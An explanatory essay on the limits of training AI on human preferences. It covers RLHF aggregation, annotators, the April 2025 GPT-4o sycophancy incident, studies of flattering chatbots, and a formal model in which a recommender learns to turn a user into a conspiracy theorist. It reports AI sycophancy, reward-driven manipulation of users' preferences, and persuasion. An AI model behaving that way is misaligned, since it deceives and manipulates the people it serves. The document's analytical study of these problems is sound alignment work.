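Defenders of RLHF can point out that many comparisons get consistent answers. If one reply fixes a bug and the other doesn't, annotators will mostly agree, and they will give the same answer next week. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality are often measured well. They also think it can be reasonable to train on a constructed preference. Someone who chooses A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can represent it as weak.

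Random answers also do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that 80% of the people with an opinion prefer A to B, but that half of the annotators have no opinion and choose at random. The share who pick A is then:

(0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 0.50) = 0.65

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but A still has the higher reward. With enough comparisons, a developer will find the right order despite the noise. She can also check for noise by repeating some items. In one worked example, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

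This defence holds only if the errors are random. If one wording sounds more alarming than another, it will sound more alarming to the next thousand annotators too. And a 65% result could mean either that half the public has no view and needs time to think, or that everyone has a view and 35% firmly disagree.

The defence is also weakest on the remote questions that a long-run goal would have to settle, because few people have a view on them yet. People may form views after discussing these questions with others, but a developer who asks them to pick a response today will get an answer even from those who have no view.

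### Two good replies that are not equal

Someone may also think carefully about two responses and still prefer neither. Suppose a man writes that his father has just died. One reply is warm and offers no advice, and the other gently explains how to arrange the funeral. An annotator may find neither better, and correcting a misplaced comma in one may not change her mind. That would mean she doesn't consider them exactly equal, since the correction would otherwise make one better.

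The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options are on a par, a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Others, such as John Broome, think it is merely vague which option is better. On either view, forced choices make the two replies look equal, because about half of the annotators will pick each one and the reward model will give both the same score.

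The corrected comma then has far too much influence on the trained system. Suppose it raises one reply's reward 0.1 above the other's. In the standard formula for the last stage of training, the odds of producing the higher-scoring reply grow by a factor of e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. With β at 50, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148. Because of the comma, a system trained this way would give nearly every bereaved person the same kind of reply. Letting raters mark ties wouldn't help, since marking a tie also treats the replies as equal.

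Chang thinks that people can resolve some hard choices by committing themselves to one of the options, as when someone chooses nursing over teaching and devotes themselves to it. Different ways of organising a society may well be on a par too. If so, it matters a great deal who makes the commitment, and people lose the chance to make it when a reward model settles the choice by accident.

### How pooled comparisons choose a winner

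Even if every annotator has a firm and complete ranking, a developer still has to combine the rankings. Suppose that 55 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 people rank them B, C, A. A would win a majority vote against either B or C by 55 to 45.

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a different winner. Each person awards two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last:

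- A: 55 × 2 = 110
- B: (55 × 1) + (45 × 2) = 145
- C: 45 × 1 = 45

A standard reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses in the order a Borda count would give, assuming plenty of data and a model that can give each response any score. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed this out for RLHF, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. The best fit makes each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, but its prediction for any single comparison may be wrong.

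If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards in this example are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's percentages add up to 110% in both columns, and the best fit requires only that these totals match. But the model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. The formula can't fit all three contests at once, so the fitted model is a compromise. Because A beats B and C by the same margin, the formula would have to give B and C equal rewards, but everyone prefers B to C.

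The outcome also depends on which responses the annotators see. If the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from a pool, B wins when C makes up more than a tenth of the pool, and A wins when C makes up less. C is not a serious contender, and it affects the result only because all 100 people prefer B to it. The pool usually comes from a language model, so the winner can depend on how often that model writes something like C. Halpern and colleagues describe a closely related problem in which adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others.

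B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, and that its critics think this favours bland answers. Many developers instead have several annotators judge each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise votes they win, which puts A first. Two common procedures therefore give different winners from the same 100 people's opinions.

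Researchers have proposed methods that avoid some of these problems. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't reduce preferences to a single score per response. Instead, it looks for a way of responding that no alternative would beat in a vote. It chooses A in this example, and when majority preferences are circular, it mixes several responses. Under fairly mild assumptions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can also show whether a population is indifferent or split into two firm camps.

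A reward model can misrank responses even when all annotators agree. In practice it scores every response using the same adjustable numbers, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this type can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers.

Students of elections have known since Borda's time that no method of counting votes is neutral. But voters know that they are voting and can find out how officials will count the votes, and many can campaign for a different system. An annotator who says that one reply is clearer than another doesn't know that she is taking part in a Borda count, or that the result may depend on how often a machine wrote a third reply. Her not knowing hardly matters for summaries, but it would be a serious objection to using her answers to decide something that binds other people.

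### Who the annotators are

Researchers often publish very little about who did the rating. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Andrew Smart and five colleagues found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four well-known papers on training with human feedback. They sorted the 576 by citation count, set aside those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

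The answers suggest that the field pays little attention to whose values it is measuring:

- 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values.
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% relied on principles.
- 90% treated values as measurable, and 53% treated them as unchanging.
- 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values an AI system should follow.

The 82% is partly due to how the team chose the papers. All four starting papers come from research on learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The choice of papers doesn't explain the 91% as well, because researchers who train on preferences have as much reason as others to say whose they are.

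The findings on the number of raters are less reliable. Smart and colleagues say that 29 of the 94 papers gave a number, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. Both can't be right, because together they imply about 126 papers with human raters. The readers also agreed on this question only 64% of the time. The numbers reported were usually below 100, although one project had 13,000 raters.

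Small groups can be good enough for simple tasks. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the system to a specific group, mostly those contractors and themselves. But even a much larger group may be unrepresentative in ways that matter. PRISM is one of the most diverse datasets available, with samples that match the census in Britain and the United States, yet its participants are all English speakers who do paid tasks online. A farmer in Bihar who has never used a chatbot could not have been included, though AI systems may affect the price of her crops.

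### What the same people wrote

Before rating anything, PRISM's participants described in a survey, in two to five sentences, how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% of people mentioned it, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter of the answers.

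People who asked for the truth also meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. An annotator from the first group and one from the last might both tick "more truthful" but choose opposite answers about vaccines. Repeating the question would not reveal that they meant different things, because each would answer consistently.

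People disagreed on some subjects. Of those who mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% supported them and 23% opposed them, often as censorship. Of all respondents, 18% said that AI systems should not be biased or try to influence their opinions, which complicates any attempt to learn lasting values from people while they use such systems.

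These percentages come from answers of about 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately. People's written answers may also poorly predict their ratings, since users who ask for honesty can still rate flattery higher. Even so, the answers include people's reasons and conditions, which ratings lack.

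Many respondents distinguished what a system should do by default from what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons can't capture such distinctions. That seems too strong, because a reward model also takes the prompt into account and can learn that people who ask for a human tone should get one. Learning a default is much harder when people disagree about what it should be. A company can get around disagreement about tone by letting each user choose, but it can't do that for the goals AI systems will pursue on everyone's behalf for the next century.

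### Language models as raters

Some developers have replaced human raters with language models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges responses against a short list of written principles. Smart and colleagues found papers that used language models to compare responses, alone or alongside human raters, and others that simulated the humans. A few used no human input in choosing what to align a system to. The usual reasons given were that people are slow, expensive and unreliable.

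There are good reasons to do this. Written principles are easier for outsiders to criticise than a million unexplained ratings, and nobody has to spend the day reading descriptions of child abuse. Language models can also be fairly good at interpreting what people say. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also had a model code the survey answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model and a person was 0.55 on a sample of the answers, compared with 0.49 between two people. The comparison slightly favours the model, because one of the two people had seen its results before finishing her own coding.

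But that model was describing opinions that 1,500 people had written down. When a model rates responses in place of people, there is no such record to check its ratings against, so developers can check them only by asking some people. A thousand ratings from one model are also much closer to one opinion than to a thousand, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

The inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found would largely disappear if language models replaced human annotators. A model can give the same greeting the same score every time, and it will rank options that no person has ever considered. Consistent scores from a person are some evidence of a real preference, but a model's consistency shows only that the software is stable. A developer who used its rankings to set a long-run goal would still have to find out whether anyone wanted the result.

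## GPT-4o and users' approval in April 2025

A company with enough customers can learn what people like without hiring annotators. ChatGPT lets users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and by April 2025 about 500 million people used it every week. Users ask about their own work, health and marriages, so they have more reason than an annotator to care about the answer. That month OpenAI used their ratings as an extra training signal for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

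Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

### Several rewards added together

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresh data, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

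An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

- candid reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- flattering reply: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favours the candid reply as long as w is below 0.375. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes would each raise it by 0.1, the developer can safely make either one alone. Making both raises w to 0.4, and training then favours flattery.

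OpenAI believes, but has not shown, that something similar happened and that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, OpenAI said without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it called its explanation an early assessment, saying that each change "may have" played a part and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The obvious test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs data, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this in either account.

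### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI can say with more confidence what it knew before the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision.

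The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and how much people used the product. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, and it will then do well in a test that uses the same kind of ratings. Testing on more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this bias.

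The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives with every conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to take expert testers more seriously, and to block a release for bad behaviour even when users like the model. In August OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measuring long-term usefulness.

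A defender of measured preferences can point out that users also helped end the episode. OpenAI was watching their feedback over the weekend and thanked those who spoke up. But someone who complains about a model in public is probably judging what it is like and what it might do to others, rather than whether she enjoyed its last reply. The complaints also worked only because OpenAI still had the old version to restore.

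### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI systems flatter people who ask for personal advice, and how the flattery affects them. They tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

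The same researchers gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The typical model explicitly took a side on 1,432 of them. The researchers report that models endorsed 47% of the statements they took a side on, on average, so the typical model endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI system that either backed them or disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering system rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it objective or fair. In two further experiments with 1,605 people and imagined conflicts, the effects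 on judgement were larger, and telling people that the advice came from an AI system did not protect them.

These experiments had no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving system talking people out of their position. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral system in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. When 1,099 people each had a single conversation, the flattering system did not make them blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Blaming the other party is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that the effect of flattery alone may be smaller than the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

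Ibrahim and colleagues found other effects over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging system, or to no system. Those with a system had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. Over that time, satisfaction with real-world social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference. The flattering group spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three systems without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

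Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report much better news in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI system, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, but which also told people things they had not considered. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no AI advice, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would grow. Accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on questions that had a right answer.

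When Conlon and Schwardmann made the system still more sycophantic, the gap shrank less, and people found the advice less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with the other experiments because the comparisons differ. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred roughly the level of flattery in commercial products to outright disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people preferred that level to a higher one. Approval may therefore rise with flattery up to roughly the level of current products and then fall. If so, training on approval would settle on the amount of flattery people like best rather than keep increasing it, but that amount need not be the one that serves them best. Users in OpenAI's A/B test apparently liked a model that was more sycophantic than the one it replaced, so approval may peak at a higher level of flattery when people are chatting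 about their own lives than when they are dividing money in an experiment.

The same study has the broadest measurements of recent models. Its opening messages were also given to 54 other models from eight companies, which were on average about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. The study dates from May 2026, so it excludes later models. It measured first replies to economists' tasks, which may reveal little about how the same models respond to someone describing a quarrel. The evidence on personal advice comes from an older model, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o that Ibrahim and colleagues instructed to flatter.

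### Several preferences in one person

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to miss his sister's wedding after an argument. The chatbot gives him two replies. In the first it assures him that he did what was right for him, and in the second it asks how she might have felt. He gives the first a thumbs-up. Like many people, he had said in a survey a month earlier that he wanted AI systems to be honest with him. A year later he and his sister are still not speaking, and he wishes the chatbot had told him to ring her.

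All three are sincere preferences of the same man about the same kind of reply. He isn't careless like the annotator who scored one greeting 10, 50 and 100, and he would probably press the same button if he saw the two replies again. A developer who wants to satisfy "the user's preference" has to choose among the three, and more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings won't help her choose.

The conflict also appears in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for signs that an assistant might be disempowering people in ways they would regret. It found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received thumbs-up at a higher rate than usual. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The paper allows for another explanation, that people may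 have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

The preference people express after reflection is often their real one, but not always. A woman whose mother died this morning may want comfort rather than an accurate account of what the hospital could have done, and she may be right to want it. Some people also spend years regretting sensible decisions. Asking people to reflect gives the developer a second measurement, usually a better-informed one, but the developer still needs a reason to let it overrule the first.

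### Asking later

The most natural fix is to collect feedback when people know more. OpenAI first responded by promising to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The three-week trial suggests that delay alone might not have helped. Throughout the trial, people with the flattering system found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and they felt increasingly understood. A company that waited three weeks to ask them about the product would have received much the same answers as on the first day. It would have learned that they were less satisfied with other people only if it had asked about their friends.

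*RLHS* (2025) also proposes giving raters more information. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a laptop will run the program she needs. A confident yes pleases her at first, even if it is wrong. Under hindsight simulation, another model simulates what would happen after she bought the laptop, and she, or a language model standing in for her, rates the advice based on that outcome. The chatbot is then rewarded much less for raising false hopes. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning several open-source models as consultancy chatbots.

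This is better than on-the-spot ratings for questions whose outcomes come soon and are easy to recognise. The brother's case is harder because a simulator would have to predict how his sister would respond to a phone call and what he would think of it afterwards. The advice may also affect his later judgement. After a year without her, he might decide, like Elster's fox, that he never much liked her company, and he would then approve of the flattering reply partly because of its effect on him.

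With a long-run goal, the developer is back to predicting the views of people not yet born.

### Competence within limits

Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan would stop using approval as the target. In *Position*, the paper that wants AI aligned to people's aspirations, they borrow a structure from constrained optimisation, where one quantity is maximised and others set limits that it may never cross. The system maximises competence, meaning how well it solves the user's actual problem. Where possible, developers measure this by what happens afterwards, such as whether the business survives or the patient recovers. The limits are:

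- Accuracy. Developers check the system's claims against the world, for instance by whether events that it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.
- Honesty. The system does not say what its own probabilities indicate is false or misleading, and does not distort its confidence or leave things out strategically to win approval.
- Lawfulness. It does not help people to fabricate evidence, pay bribes or evade the courts.

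No gain in competence justifies breaching these limits. For example, a system may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no reply satisfies every limit, the system refuses.

Kazeev and Phan require honesty in their proposal because a system that maximised outcomes alone would learn to deceive people for their own good. People often do better when they are overconfident. For example, more patients may take a treatment as directed if a doctor exaggerates how well it works, and the system would learn to exaggerate in the same way. Kazeev and Phan regard this as the mirror image of sycophancy, which deceives people to please them.

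The proposal would clearly forbid praising a hopeless business plan as brilliant. It applies less clearly to telling the brother "You did what was right for you," which contains almost nothing that anyone could check. The rule against strategic omission might require the chatbot to mention his sister's side, but somebody has to decide which omissions count. Kazeev and Phan suggest measuring advice about relationships by whether the relationship recovers, but for some people, staying away from a relative is the better outcome. They also say that the user's goal determines which outcome to measure, and the brother's goal may have been to hear that he was right. If the developer decides that he really wanted a reconciliation, she is again choosing among his preferences.

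Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that somebody must choose the limits by arguing that each limit can be judged against something other than popular opinion, as accuracy can be judged against the facts. They would publish the limits with reasons and let researchers, regulators and the people affected challenge them. They add, correctly, that the alternative is hardly democratic, because "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever annotators a company paid. But they also insist that the quality of a norm is distinct from the legitimacy of the process that produced it, and this counts against them too, because people with no authority to impose limits can still produce a sound set. How strict the limits can be also depends partly on users' approval. Kazeev and Phan concede that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them over a sales pitch, so they accept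 a standard of integrity somewhat above society's own and hope to raise it over time.

OpenAI's experience gives some support to both sides. The company had already chosen and written down a rule against sycophancy, but the rule did not stop the release, because nobody had built a test for it and users' approval looked like better evidence. Without a written rule, though, OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why a model that its users liked was a mistake.

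Even if everyone accepted these limits, they would not determine a long-run goal. A system could be accurate, honest and lawful while working towards a world with ten billion people or one with a hundred billion. The proposal also depends on a user who brings a problem and can say what would count as solving it, and a system that pursues an objective for a century has no such user for most of that time.

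## A recommender that can change its user

Recommender systems choose the next video or post that people see on sites like YouTube. Months of recommendations may change what people enjoy watching, whereas a chatbot can flatter them without changing what they want from it. If a recommender changes their tastes and learns from their clicks, it is learning from preferences that it helped to produce. Stuart Russell had this in mind when he warned that a machine might make people easier to satisfy.

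In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues model this worry mathematically. Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this to happen, but once it has, he welcomes conspiracy content and would object if the system stopped showing it.

### Two versions of Bob

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of states of the world, actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that assigns a reward to each step. The system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

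Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give the step from s to s′ under action a if they were in cognitive state θ. The same step can therefore get different scores under different cognitive states, including ones the person was not in when it happened.

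A policy is optimal for a given θ if it earns the highest expected total when that version of the person scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach. In symbols, no policy π maximises

E[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ]

for all θ in Θ at once. When a problem is unambiguous, the developer can simply use the policy that every version of the person prefers. Bob's problem is ambiguous, as his scores for a single step show.

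| | The system leaves Bob alone | The system shows him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist after one step of seeing conspiracy content, and he reverts after one step without it. At present, he wants the system never to show him such content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he wants the system always to show it, even if he later recovers.

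A recommender that tries to maximize clicks over time in effect adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment. Bob scores the first step of influence at −100 but, once it has changed him, scores every later step at +100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system always leaves him alone | Total if it always influences him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

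Influencing Bob starts to benefit the system at the third step. The system learns to convert him because that policy gives the highest total reward, and it can learn this without disliking Bob or having any interest in conspiracies.

One objection is that if Bob really hates the idea, perhaps he should have scored the first step at −1,000. Influencing him would then give the higher total from the thirteenth step instead of the third. He could choose a still larger number, but the conspiracy theorist could do the same, and neither would ever have reason to stop. Adding the scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute this even for one person at two times.

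Another suggestion is to use a single reward function that treats Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world. But someone still has to decide how the reward should depend on his state of mind. If each step gets the score Bob would give it at the time, the totals are the same as before.

### How far ahead the system plans

Influencing Bob scores 110 points less than leaving him alone in the first step, and 90 more in each later step. A much smaller gain would still favor influence over a long enough period. If the conspiracy theorist valued his content at only 11 points a step, 1 more than the present Bob gives for being left alone, influence would give a higher total from the 112th step. A system that made one recommendation a day would have an incentive to convert him if it planned four months ahead.

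Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second to the first. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it. Then a system that adds up real-time scores and plans far enough ahead will do best by making the change. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive a long-run goal from moment-by-moment approval, because over a century, making people even slightly easier to please would make up for a large initial loss of approval.

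The obvious remedy is to shorten the system's horizon, but changing the horizon may protect users from one kind of influence and expose them to another. A system trained to look two steps ahead can't learn a form of manipulation that takes ten steps, and it has no incentive to give up reward now to gain more at the fifth step. But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click today and leaves the user disillusioned with the site tomorrow. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait to anyone who still trusts the headlines, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait reduces clicks over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

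### Eight ways to score a changing person

If adjusting the horizon isn't enough, a developer has to decide which version of the person should score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Satisfaction as it happens | Favours turning people into versions who are easier to please |
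| Final reward | The person at the end | Approval in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever they wanted then | Can entrench those wants, or satisfy them at the later person's expense |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | What that person would have wanted at each date | Gives up on helping people to develop better preferences than they would have had, and can still favour harmful influence |
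| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only under policies that leave the development of their preferences unchanged | Satisfaction without influence | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Immediate satisfaction | Favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Whatever that version wants | Somebody has to pick the version |
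| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Improvements that no version would reject | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward scores every step by the preferences Bob had on the first day. If he starts with his present preferences, the system leaves him alone, because his later opinions don't count and it gains nothing by changing them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to convert him again if he ever comes to his senses. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the outset, which might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

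Measuring Bob's preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

Scoring everything by people's initial preferences can also lead them to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and wishes to stop. A system that scores every step by his original ambition will urge him to become a poet and then keep him in that life, although each step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

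Under final reward, the best policy for Derek is to push him into poetry at every step except the last, and then let him stop. Presumably he then recovers his old ambition and approves, in retrospect, of the years he hated.

Five of the eight objectives would leave the present Bob alone, but three of those five (initial reward, natural shifts and myopic reward) would push Derek into poetry. Real-time reward would leave Derek alone but convert Bob. Apart from privileged reward, whose result depends on the designer's choice, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both results, by having the system do nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts on these cases are value judgements and that readers may disagree. Many people admire writers who accepted misery for their work, and might think that Derek's assistant did him a favour.

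### Changes that every version accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It starts with what they call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks it at least as good as having no system at all:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the total that version θ expects to award, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the developer looks for a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the others. Under this rule, the system may influence people only in ways that none of their possible selves would regret.

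Over three steps, the present Bob scores doing nothing at 30. He scores a plan with even one step of conspiracy content at most 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes it, and doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

Versions of Bob who may never exist also have a veto. Suppose the system could show him a good documentary about vaccines. The present Bob would rate it 20, above the 10 he gives to being left alone. The conspiracy theorist he might have become would rate it −150, below the −100 he gives to being left alone. ParetoUD therefore forbids the documentary, even though Bob is not a conspiracy theorist and nobody plans to make him one. A system that can change people in more ways faces more of these vetoes, so the rule is strictest for the most capable systems. That may be sensible when deciding whether to deploy a system at all, but it is a poor guide to choosing what to show Bob.

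*Constructive Alignment* similarly criticizes the rule because it would often recommend inaction in practice. The paper overstates this slightly by saying that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the first part of the rule, but it fails the second if some other policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They say that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

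Even unanimous approval may not make influence acceptable. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD selects this policy because every version of the man prefers the result to no help. Carroll and colleagues describe the case as hard to assess. The rule takes into account how each version rates the outcome, but not whether the system achieved it by informing the man or by frightening him.

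The comparison with doing nothing is also hard to apply, because a recommender has to show people something, and even a plain list of the newest posts will influence them. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing because a site ranked by users' votes would show it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### From the model to real training

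Carroll and colleagues argue that developers unknowingly choose an objective such as real-time reward or initial reward whenever they train on preferences as though these never changed. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement match real-time reward fairly closely, because they add up clicks that each come from the user as he is at that moment.

The match between objective and training method is looser for language models. On one interpretation, a developer who fits a reward model and then trains a system against it for many steps is using initial reward, because the reward model reflects the preferences people had when they supplied the data. But the paper's comparison lists standard RLHF under two other objectives. It resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it and the reply may already have influenced them. It also resembles myopic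 reward, presumably because the usual training scores one reply at a time. These two objectives recommend opposite policies for Bob, so predicting how an RLHF-trained system will treat its users requires knowing which resemblance matters more.

The model also has a single person who both gives the scores and undergoes the change. In RLHF, the annotator and the user are usually different people. A system might learn to win over annotators within one reply, then do the same to users over months of conversation. None of the eight objectives quite describes this case. Carroll and colleagues say that all their comparisons with real methods rest on simplifications. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would.

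### How far AI systems can shift people's views

In the model, the system converts Bob in a single step. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how easily AI systems change real people's opinions. It reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

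The AI systems moved people about 13 points further towards the proposal than a chat about something unrelated did. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although they had helped to choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

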